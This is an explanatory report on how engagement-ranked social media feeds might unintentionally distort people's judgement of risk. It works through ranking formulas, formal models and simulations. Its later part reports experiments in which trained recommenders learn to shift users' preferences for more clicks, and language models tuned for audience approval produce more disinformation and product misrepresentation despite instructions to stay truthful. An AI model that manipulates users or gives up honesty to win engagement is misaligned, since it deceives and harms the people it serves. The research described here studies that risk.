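# How engagement-ranked feeds can distort public judgement of risk and data without anyone intending it

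## How a ranked feed works and what unintended distortion would mean

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open a service such as Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn or X. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large services now favour an engagement-based feed, in which software ranks posts by how much it predicts the user will engage with each one. Engagement means recorded behaviour towards a post, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The order matters because few people reach the bottom of their feed. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) cites Instagram's figure that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

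This section examines the claim that engagement-based feeds favour emotional material and so leave people worse at judging how common, likely or certain things are, although nobody intended this. The claim is narrower than many criticisms of these feeds, which blame them for harms ranging from lost sleep to political violence. Whether it is true depends on several factual questions, and it helps to know first what the software computes.

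### From candidate posts to a sorted list

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and lawmakers, describes the usual sequence. The platform first removes posts that break its rules. A fast, rough filter then picks candidates from a pool that can contain billions of items. A slower model scores each candidate, and the software sorts them by score. A last pass adjusts the order for other reasons, such as to stop one account from filling the screen. Only a few hundred candidates reach the scoring stage on Instagram, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and LinkedIn's numbers are similar.

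To score a post, a model trained on records of past behaviour estimates the chance that this user will take each of several actions on it. LinkedIn's model works from up to 1,000 posts recently shown to the member, together with what the member did about each, as Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, explain. In the notes to its ranking code, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including likes, replies, reposts, blocks and reports. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

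score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

In an invented example with two posts, a user can only like or reply. The user has a 10% chance of liking the calm post and a 1% chance of replying to it. For the provocative post, the chances are 4% for a like and 5% for a reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
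|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Provocative | 4% | 5% | 0.54 | 0.09 |

With the heavier weight on replies, the calm post scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 and the provocative one scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.54, so the provocative post ranks first. With equal weights, the calm post ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 1.5, which is fairly small. According to Narayanan, Facebook at one time counted a reshare as 30 likes. The formula does not include tone, and changing the reply weight alone reverses the order of the same two posts for the same user.

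Weights can also be negative. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this user will press "not interested" on the provocative post, and that action has a weight of −20. This lowers the post's score by 0.40 to 0.14, again below the calm post's score. So a weighted sum does not inherently rank provocative posts higher. The ranking depends on which actions people take, how reliably they take them, and who or what chooses the weights.

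Instagram largely automates the choice of weights. Chen and colleagues describe a search procedure that tunes them on live traffic to improve a few headline metrics. Engineers can use this procedure without having an opinion about calm or provocative posts. The headline metrics also tend to measure engagement or something closely related to it. For example, when LinkedIn replaced its ranking model, Hertel and colleagues reported success as 2.10% more time spent and 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares.

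Some companies are moving from the staged design to a single model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes one at the streaming service Yandex Music that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages. The Chinese company Tencent is working towards the same design, although its deployed ranker still gives each item its own score, according to *TGR* (2026). The design has changed more than the aim. Yandex trained the new model to copy the ranking preferences of its production system, and the main reported result was a 1.41% rise in active users.

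### What a click stands in for

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Companies want revenue, users content enough to come back, and perhaps some civic good. Narayanan points out that these goals can't guide the choice of which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace how that single choice affects revenue, contentment or civic good. Clicks can serve as a proxy because, for every post shown, the company can see at once whether the person clicked.

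People click for many reasons. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, mention users who reply out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Both leave the same record as a satisfied user. Moehring and colleagues add that a completed survey or a changed setting is fairly clear evidence of what someone wants, whereas a comment may express approval or disgust. Ranking systems rely on the signals that are plentiful and easy to collect.

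Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in the 1970s about monetary policy, and Marilyn Strathern gave it this popular wording in 1997 (quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which this happens, each with a plausible counterpart in a feed.

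The simplest way an engagement measure can mislead is statistical. If a post's score is its true value plus random noise, posts picked for very high scores will tend to have both high value and lucky noise. When value and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a post that scores four points above average has an expected value only two points above average. Only a better measure can remove this error, however good the platform's intentions. A different failure occurs at the extremes, where a relationship learned on ordinary posts (more replies, more interest) may break down among posts with enormous numbers of replies. The platform can also make the measure less reliable by its own actions, say by adding prompts that raise replies without making anything more worth reading. Finally, other people can exploit the measure for their own goals, as posters do when they learn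 which posts do well and produce more of them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) simulates a recommender whose measure incorrectly estimates how addicted its user will become. The measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but when the measure is at its maximum of about 61,000, the goal is only 986. The simulation is a toy model, offered as suggestive rather than compelling, but it shows that the goal can be low where the measure is highest, even when the two correlate well on average. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) likewise finds, in theory and in simulation, that optimising engagement can considerably reduce the value users get.

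Whether a feed shows users what they value is a separate question from whether it helps them judge risk accurately. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the link between a proxy and the goal the optimiser intends, and feed designers do not usually intend to teach users facts such as the true rate of burglary. Damage to judgement would then be a side effect of the ranking rather than a Goodhart effect, and a better proxy for satisfaction might not reduce it. Narayanan remarks that people who consume election misinformation may love it. A feed built on stated preferences (what users say they want to see) could therefore please them more without informing them better.

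### Base rates, missing denominators and calibration

A base rate is how common something is in the whole population from which the examples come. Suppose someone sees 20 videos of aircraft emergencies in a month, and the videos cover every emergency. If there were 3 million flights that month, the rate is one in 150,000; if there were 30,000, it is one in 1,500. The videos look the same in both cases. The viewer is missing the denominator, which is the total number of flights, because nearly all flights are uneventful and hardly anybody films those. A chronological feed leaves out the denominator too, so the case against ranking has to be that it makes the sample less representative.

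Feed engineers have the same problem with their own numbers. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's predicted chance of a like had a correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer had liked posts in the past. A high prediction may therefore reflect the viewer's habit of liking posts more than anything about the post itself. To correct for this, they kept the raw prediction and added a second term for how far it exceeds the baseline, but users scrolling through aircraft videos get no such correction.

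A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If only half of them happen, the person is overconfident. Someone can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Most writing conveys confidence through hedges, words such as "may" or "suggests" that mark a claim as uncertain. Readers who see a tentative finding without its hedge can't tell that it was tentative.

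These ideas help distinguish a wrong estimate of a fact from a weaker ability to weigh evidence, two outcomes that arguments about social media often confuse. Suppose the person with the aircraft videos greatly overestimates the risk, and a friend then tells her the number of flights. If her estimate drops to about the right level, the problem was her information, not her reasoning. If she has both figures and still cannot use them, the problem is her reasoning. Even then, a researcher would have to show that the feed caused it, since many people found such problems hard before feeds existed. There is far more evidence on wrong estimates than on weakened reasoning, and a study of one cannot substitute for a study of the other.

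### Capture without a captor

Some writers call the feared end state "epistemic capture", a phrase with no settled definition. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, uses "epistemic capture or lock-in" for the danger that AI systems will shape the knowledge and preferences they are supposed to serve. In the study of regulation, "capture" already means that an industry has bent its regulator to its own interests. Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues (2021), in *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture*, trace how lobbyists do this through science, first disputing the evidence and eventually the idea of regulating at all. In a subtler form, cultural capture, the industry persuades regulators to see the world as it does. Cultural capture is better studied than epistemic capture, but researchers also describe it in different ways. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025),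 in *Cultural capture among regulators*, reviewed 39 works and counted seven descriptions and ten mechanisms.

The unintended effects of ranking are more like "value capture", which nobody has to plan, than like the effects of lobbying. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines the term by three conditions: someone has values that are rich or still forming; their surroundings offer a simplified, often numerical, version of those values; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen's examples include people who join Twitter for fun and connection and end up caring about follower counts.

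In the rest of this report, epistemic capture extends the idea from values to beliefs. It is a state in which what people believe, and how they weigh evidence, comes to follow what a system's metric rewards. Unintended drift, the process that might lead to it, is a change in content or belief that optimisation and adaptation produce and that no person or group aimed at. A user who thinks burglary is twice as common as it is has made an error they may soon correct, which is not enough to count as capture. Nguyen also excludes the controlled use of a proxy, where people check it against what they care about and drop it when it fails. By the same reasoning, someone who treats the feed as a skewed selection and looks up the figures elsewhere is not captured, however long they spend on the feed.

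### Three grades of intent

A distortion described as "unintended" may be one that nobody knows about, one that people at the company know about and leave in place, or one that somebody wants.

A company could plausibly be unaware that its feed distorts public judgement, because the standard test of a new ranking can miss this type of harm. In an A/B test, the company applies the change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Narayanan notes that this comparison assumes one user's behaviour is independent of another's. If a ranking change makes the public's beliefs less accurate, it affects both groups, so the test may find no difference between them. The test will also miss any effect that nobody has thought to measure, such as a change in how well users estimate risks.

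Facebook knew of a related pattern by 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that year that people engage more with posts the closer these come to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called the pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues, who quote him, argue that it reflects design choices, because posters respond to the kinds of engagement that the ranking rewards. Either way, a company that knows about the pattern and keeps its ranking unchanged can't plead ignorance of it, though it may still know nothing about any effect on users' sense of probability.

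Intent also has to be judged separately for each person and each effect. In a passage on Fox News, Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who said that the team deliberately posted divisive material to draw comments. If readers also came away with a distorted idea of how common some crime is, perhaps nobody intended that. Propagandists who do want people to misjudge a risk can use the same ranking, in which case they intend the distortion but the platform does not.

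### Five links, each of which can fail

The whole claim is a chain, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of it.

1. Ranking favours emotional posts. The test is amplification: how much more often a kind of post appears under one ranking than under a comparison ranking, usually a chronological one. An angry feed proves little if the followed accounts are just as angry. Formal models and experiments on trained systems can establish that optimising for engagement could have this effect without anyone asking for it. Company documents and audits of live feeds bear on whether it does.

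2. Information about probability and reliability gets lost. This does not follow from emotional content alone, since a furious post can quote an exact rate with its denominator, and a press release can drop the hedge before any feed is involved. The evidence comes from studies of how uncertain claims, numbers and anecdotes spread.

3. Exposure changes estimates or reasoning. People may discount what they see, or rely on other sources. Laboratory work can isolate the effect of emotion on a probability judgement, though in artificial conditions. Field experiments change people's real feeds, though mostly for weeks or months, and what they measure afterwards is more often attitudes than probability judgement.

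4. Posters adapt. If they learn what the ranking rewards, there is a supply effect, and even users of a chronological feed will meet the altered posts. The lesson may be hard to learn, however. Narayanan cites a 2016 study in which the best model explained no more than half the variation in retweets, and did hardly better than a model that ignored what the tweet said. Records of what posters do after a success or a failure are the direct evidence.

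5. Effects build up over years. They might equally fade or reverse. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year, which nobody could have read off a short test. Repeated surveys of numeracy and factual beliefs cover the right span of time, but they cannot separate feeds from everything else that changed.

The first three links must all hold for the feed to distort public judgement. If each has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. Adaptation by posters and slow accumulation can then make a real effect larger, but neither would matter for public judgement if exposure did not change people's estimates or reasoning.

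## Formal models of ranking by engagement

A formal model describes the platform, its users and its posters with a few equations, so that anyone can check which assumptions lead to which results. The most informative models of unintended distortion are those in which everyone means well, because if harm still appears in them, bad motives are not necessary to produce it.

### A platform that wants to please and sees only behaviour

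In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips without knowing whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and reads posts one after another. Each post is worth v to the considered self while that self is still interested, and reading it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, the considered self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability h, a post hooks it, and the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call content's tendency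 to hook the impulsive self "moreishness".

A visit therefore has two phases. The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would rather leave, but stays for as long as one post after another hooks the impulsive self. This phase lasts h/(1 − h) posts on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives:

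welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − hW/(1 − h)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + h/(1 − h)

Take v = 3 and W = 1. Every post that moreishness adds to the visit then takes one unit away from welfare.

| Feed | q | h | Posts read per visit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
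| Holds the user's considered interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Two of these feeds keep the user for five posts, but one leaves her with a welfare of 1 and the other with 10. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps raising h because engagement keeps rising, h reaches 0.8, where the user gains nothing from her visits. Just beyond that point she expects to lose by visiting and stops, so engagement falls from six posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts.

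The paper also proves that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best welfare available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per post. In an example of the second case, someone who wants to pair a set of earphones watches several poor videos when one good one would have been enough. Some moreishness can even increase welfare if the more moreish posts are also more enjoyable. If v rises from 3 towards 4 as h rises from 0 towards 1, welfare in the numerical example climbs slightly until h is about 0.29 and then falls.

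The premise that people's behaviour departs from their wishes has support. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, again found a gap between the two. Participants also thought that an engagement-maximising feed promoted provocative posts against users' real preferences, though this is evidence of how they experience such feeds more than of how the ranking works.

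Users could try to correct the system by refusing to open tempting posts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would take when a user's considered self decides whether to open a post and her impulsive self decides how long to stay. If tempting posts hold her for ten minutes and useful ones for four, she has to open fewer than 40% of the tempting posts before the useful ones bring the system more of her time. Each refusal gives up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for people who plan far enough ahead. Users whose planning horizon is below a critical length end up serving the system's objective. A small signal of disinterest that takes some effort, such as an extra click, considerably shortens the horizon they need.

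These models deal with users' satisfaction and include no facts that users could get wrong. To explain how a feed could lead users to misjudge facts, one has to look at the mix of posts in it.

### The feed as a biased sample

Suppose a share p of the posts a user could see are reports of violent crime, and the ranking shows each of them a times as readily as any other post. If p is 6%, then 6 of every 100 available posts are crime reports. With a = 3 they take up as much room as 18 ordinary posts would, beside the 94 others, so they fill 18/112 of the feed, or 16%. In general:

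share of the feed = pa / (pa + 1 − p)

| True share of posts | Share of feed if a = 1.1 | If a = 3 | If a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 6% | 6.6% | 16% | 39% |
| 50% | 52% | 75% | 91% |

Rare kinds of post gain the most in proportion to their original share. With a = 3, a kind that makes up one in a thousand posts appears almost three times as often in the feed as it does among all posts, while a kind that makes up half of all posts rises only to three quarters of the feed. Many of the risks that frighten people are rare, so readers could misjudge those risks the most.

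The figure a also differs slightly from the amplification an audit would measure. Comparing this feed with a chronological one would show crime reports rising from 6% to 16%, an amplification of 2.7. For a kind of post that makes up 50% of the chronological feed, the same a gives an amplification of only 1.5. Two audits can therefore report different amplification for two kinds of post that the ranking favours equally.

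A reader who takes the feed at face value will conclude that 16% of posts are about violent crime. That would be a sensible estimate if the feed were a random sample. To correct it, she would divide the odds she sees, 18 to 94, by *a*, which gives the original odds of 6 to 94. But she has to know *a*. A guess of 2 gives 8.7%, and a guess of 6 gives 3.1%. She can't work out *a* from the feed, because the ranking left out the posts she would need.

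Many readers may not realise there is anything to correct. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that rank strongly influenced which posts people chose on Reddit's popular page, though participants rarely mentioned it as a reason. It also cites an earlier study in which more than half of 40 participants did not know that software selected their Facebook feed. That sample was small, and awareness may well have grown since.

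Even a perfect correction for ranking recovers only how common something is among posts, which can be far from how common it is among events. Suppose something goes wrong on one outing in a thousand, and people are 64 times as likely to post about such an outing as about an ordinary one. About 6% of posts about outings will then describe trouble, and ranking with a = 3 raises the share readers see to 16%. Undoing the ranking returns the share to 6%, which is still some 60 times the true rate, so most of the distortion in this invented case comes from what people choose to post.

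Who follows whom can also mislead people. *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (2024) describes the "majority illusion", in which people in a network perceive a trait as more common than it is. This can happen when the few people who have the trait are unusually well connected, so many others see them. A study that attributes a wrong estimate to ranking therefore has to separate the effect of ranking from other sources of bias.

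### Posters who copy what works

So far the stock of posts has stayed fixed. Suppose now that angry posts earn 12 likes each and calm ones 10, and that posters copy what they see in proportion to its reward. If a share x of this round's posts are angry, the next round's share is:

new share = 12x / (12x + 10(1 − x))

This multiplies the ratio of angry to calm posts by 1.2 every round. Starting from 10%, the angry share is 12% after one round, 22% after five and 41% after ten. It passes 50% in the thirteenth round. No one in the model wants an angrier platform. Readers respond to the posts they like, and each poster adjusts slightly towards what did well.

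Ranking may not cause all of this increase, because readers might slightly prefer angry posts even in a chronological feed. If the rewards there were 11 for angry posts and 10 for others, copying would still raise the angry share to 22% in ten rounds, and ranking would account only for the rise from 22% to 41%.

Copying also changes what both groups in an A/B test see. Suppose that after ten rounds a company compares a ranked feed, with a = 3, to a chronological one. Angry posts fill 67% of the ranked feed and 41% of the chronological feed, so the measured effect of ranking is 26 percentage points. That figure excludes the earlier rise from 10% to 41%.

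The result depends on rewards staying constant, but anger may lose its novelty. If an angry post earns 12 likes when 10% of posts are angry, but only 10 likes when 20% are, the angry share settles at 20%. The model also assumes that posters can tell what earned the likes.

In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026), creators and audiences follow the same kind of copying rule. Creators choose between good content, which is costly to make, and poor content, which is free, and earn the same amount per view for either. Audiences choose between searching for good content, which takes effort, and taking whatever comes. The state in which nobody searches and nobody makes good content is always stable, so a small improvement dies out. When the effort of searching outweighs the most it can gain, this state is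 the only possible outcome, and paying creators more per view doesn't help.

With other settings, good content can persist even when few consumers search for it. In one of the paper's examples, there are 20 creators and 100 consumers, each consumer has time for half of the available content, and searching takes little effort compared with the benefit of good content. The formulas give a steady state in which about 93% of creators make good content while only about 4% of consumers search for it. These few consumers are enough because all their views go to good content. The model has no ranking algorithm, and passive consumers see a random selection, so a collapse in quality does not require an engagement-based feed.

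Remedies can backfire when creators respond to them. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) studies creators who compete for recommendations and can raise engagement either by improving their content or, with less effort, by using tricks such as clickbait headlines. When the tricks become harder to use, average quality falls at equilibrium, the state in which no creator gains by changing course alone. The paper adds that a platform that cares only about engagement might do better by not ranking for it, once it accounts for how creators will react.

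### When ranking and opinions shape each other

In a closed-loop model, the feed changes people's opinions, their opinions change what they engage with, and their engagement changes the feed. Most such models place opinions on a line from −1 to 1. No point on this line represents the true answer, so moving towards an extreme does not mean getting a fact wrong or becoming less able to weigh evidence. The models are relevant to judgement only by analogy, because they show how a feedback loop can shift a population's opinions without anyone intending the result.

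*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates 500 users over 1,000 rounds of recommended videos. When the recommender strongly favoured what had worked before, a population that started mostly neutral became more divided. The spread of its opinions grew by about 34%, and a measure of extremism grew by about 69%. A population that was already polarised moved closer together under the same recommender. When one near-neutral video went viral, it drew nearly everyone towards its position.

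Much of this follows from the model's assumptions that extreme videos attract users and persuade them. Users watch more of a video when it is on their side, and more still when it is also extreme. With the paper's settings, a user with an opinion of 0.5 watches 78% of a video that matches her view exactly, 92% of one at the extreme of her own side and 8% of one at the opposite extreme. In the main simulations, a single video at 1, the extreme of her side, moves her opinion from 0.5 to about 0.92. Davidson and Ye repeated the simulations with users who are much harder to influence, whom the same video would move only to 0.59. The effects were smaller but followed the same general pattern.

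Many other models assume that people engage with what they agree with. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) defines satisfaction as closeness between a user's opinion and the creator's. A recommender that always picks the closest match sorts creators into clusters of opinion. One that draws on the user's wider social network produces fewer clusters, though users are somewhat less satisfied. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) also rewards agreement between post and user, but subtracts penalties for unwanted effects. It finds that poorly chosen settings still produce undesirable opinion dynamics. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) studies a related model, in which the weights on such terms determine whether the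 design problem has a well-behaved solution.

Data on angry replies contradict the assumption that engagement means agreement, at least as a general rule. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) examined "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, on the Japanese-language part of X. Replies and quote posts aimed at ragebait contained substantially more anger, fear and disgust. Some of the people replying may have shared the post's anger at a third party, so an angry reply can mean agreement or disagreement, and a ranking that rewards replies counts both. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) acknowledges that people also engage with content that enrages them, although its own model pushes opinions to extremes through agreement.

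Changing this assumption can reverse the result. If the user at 0.5 watches 92% of a video from the opposite extreme because it infuriates her, Davidson and Ye's rule for updating opinions would move her to about −0.75, on the other side of the argument. The rule treats time spent watching as persuasion, so a feed full of enraging opponents would convert people or draw them together. To get polarisation from such a feed, a modeller has to assume that hostile content pushes people away. The direction of the outcome depends on why people engage and what exposure does to them, and algebra cannot determine either.

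*Spiral of Silence* (2025) does allow for negative reactions, by letting readers dislike posts as well as like them. In its model, there is more toxic content at equilibrium when toxic creators value dislikes. This effect comes from what creators post and doesn't require any reader's opinion to change.

A stronger test is to measure people's behaviour first and then build the feedback loop. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues first showed 432 Americans lists of ten news items in random order, labelled left, centre or right. People tended to click on their own side's news. Those with extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they clicked, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. The researchers built a model from these figures and then tested it on 1,534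 new participants, whose clicks and shares changed the order of the lists shown to later participants.

Half of the lists were ranked by clicks alone and were the same for everyone. The other half were ranked by the activity of people with similar politics, with a click followed by a like or share given 101 times the weight of a plain click. On these lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme news from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist news. Centrist participants' clicks didn't change significantly. Across topics and rankings, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the results.

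This is good evidence that the loop works on real people, though under favourable conditions. The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, and in the simulations personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. Each combination of topic and ranking had only three independent lists. Participants had to click on one item and could then like it, share it, do both or do neither, so the experiment could not record angry comments. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read and do not claim that anyone's opinion changed.

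### Simulated users who can read

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* that models representing opinions as numbers may treat a calm post and an aggressive one as identical if they take the same stance. This is a serious gap for a claim about emotional material. Their simulation uses a language model, software that reads and writes text, to play each user. Recommendations raised average polarisation by up to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the recommender chose recipients by shared connections or similar opinions and did not predict engagement, so the result provides little evidence about engagement-based feeds in particular.

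*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated 500 users with descriptions based on an American election survey and a feed that mixed posts from followed accounts with widely reposted ones. Of the links that formed among Democrats and Republicans, only about 8% crossed party lines, and more partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly, but it also strengthened the correlation between extremity and influence. If engagement ranking were the main cause of that correlation, a chronological feed would be expected to weaken it. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background.

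Another explanation for the segregation is that the simulated users were caricatures. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, kept the same simulated platform but removed a few partisan lines from the users' private descriptions about their party, how they had voted, and whom they loved and hated. This raised the share of links between parties from almost zero to near the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter. The full descriptions had polarised the users before they met anyone, leading them to rate the two parties about 15 points further apart on a 100-point scale than the survey respondents had. No version of the descriptions matched all the real-world benchmarks.

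The design of a simulated feed can also build in the result the simulation is meant to test. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) uses a recommender that mildly favours posts matching each user's interests, and warns that this choice could itself create echo chambers. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), researchers expected curated feeds to produce more engagement than a chronological one. However, their simulated users were unrealistically active, and the differences between feeds narrowed or disappeared as the researchers pushed the users harder towards realistic behaviour.

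### From possibility to size

Models show that distortion can arise without anyone wanting it. This happens in the models of the well-meaning platform and the copying posters, and in simulations where recommenders learn to shift their users' preferences. Models also show which conditions matter, such as whether posts hook people against their wishes, whether ranking adds to the reward for anger, and whether readers know how the feed selected its contents.

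The models can't show whether these conditions hold on any actual service, or how large the effect is if they do. The same formulas can give alarming or trivial results, depending on the inputs. If the ranking shows crime reports only 1.1 times as readily as other posts, their share of the feed goes from 6% to 6.6%, which would hardly alter anyone's estimate. If angry posts earn 10.2 likes against 10 for calm ones, ten rounds of copying raise their share from 10% to 12%.

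## Experiments on systems trained to win engagement

In a formal model, the modeller specifies how the platform behaves, whereas in the experiments in this section a system learns its behaviour through training. Researchers reward the system for clicks or approval, include nothing about manipulation in the reward, and then observe what it does. The early experiments used simulated recommenders, and the later ones mostly use language models.

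### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A hypothetical user clicks on 40% of the left-wing posts she sees and 10% of the right-wing ones. A recommender that shows her 30 left-wing posts can expect 12 clicks. But if seeing ten right-wing posts annoys her so much that she then clicks on 75% of left-wing posts, the recommender can expect 16 clicks by showing her ten right-wing posts (1 click) followed by twenty left-wing ones (15 clicks).

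A recommender that looks only one step ahead will not find this plan, because a right-wing post is always the worse choice for the next click. A recommender that maximizes clicks over all 30 posts can gain four clicks by making the user more partisan. The gain depends on how easily she changes. If ten right-wing posts raised her rate only to 55%, the two plans would get the same number of clicks.

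The starting rates and the 75% ceiling come from a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). It used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. The recommender drew on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and its five simulated users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The recommender learned a three-stage routine that began by testing what the user clicked on. With a left-wing user, it then showed mostly right-wing posts for about a quarter of the session and mostly left-wing posts for the second half. With right-wing users it did the opposite. With the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, it followed his existing preferences.

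Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering when it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. A feed that changes people's tastes by accident does not meet this definition.

The researchers built in the assumption that opposing posts polarise people, so the simulation is not evidence that they do. A much cruder recommender got about as many clicks by showing random posts for the first third of the session and then staying with whichever source had done best. Training repeatedly led to manipulation even though there was little to gain from it.

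In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measured how far a recommender moves its users' preferences. They scored the posts each simulated user chose against three sets of preferences: those she held when she chose, those she started with, and those she would have developed if the recommender had picked posts at random.

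| Recommender | Engagement (preferences at the time) | Scored by starting preferences | Scored by preferences under random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender won 31% more engagement than the one-step version, but the posts users ended up choosing had no value to them by their original preferences. The one-step recommender also shifted preferences, though less. Adding the other two scores to the reward kept the long-term recommender much closer to what users had originally wanted, but reduced its engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which changing users' preferences would increase engagement, because simulated users with certain preferences chose less randomly and so were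 easier to please.

Training a system to count only immediate rewards is not a complete safeguard. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for example by driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive "hidden" if the system does not act on it. They tested what makes systems start acting on it, using a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Learners that counted only the current round nearly always refused to cooperate, as expected. Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better, so the copying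 spread cooperation even though no learner counted future rounds. In a simulated news service, the same procedure sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users who stayed.

Companies also choose between competing rankings, in A/B tests and in automated searches like the one Chen and colleagues describe at Instagram. This selection could favour rankings that change users in profitable ways, even if each ranking predicts only the next action, but nobody has shown that it does. In the simulated news service, the copying procedure increased the changes in users only among learners that were already more than 60% accurate.

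### Language models that compete for an audience

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing posts, a language model writes new ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. For each product, candidate or article, the audience chose between two messages, and training made the models more likely to write messages like the winner. In the training variant that generally worked best, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Both models had instructions to stay truthful.

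To measure success, El and Zou set each trained model against its untrained version. A gain of 5 points means that the audience chose the trained model 55% of the time. GPT-4o then checked every message for faults. These are the results for the variant with comments:

| Task | Fault | Qwen: gain | Qwen: messages with the fault | Llama: gain | Llama: messages with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
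| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
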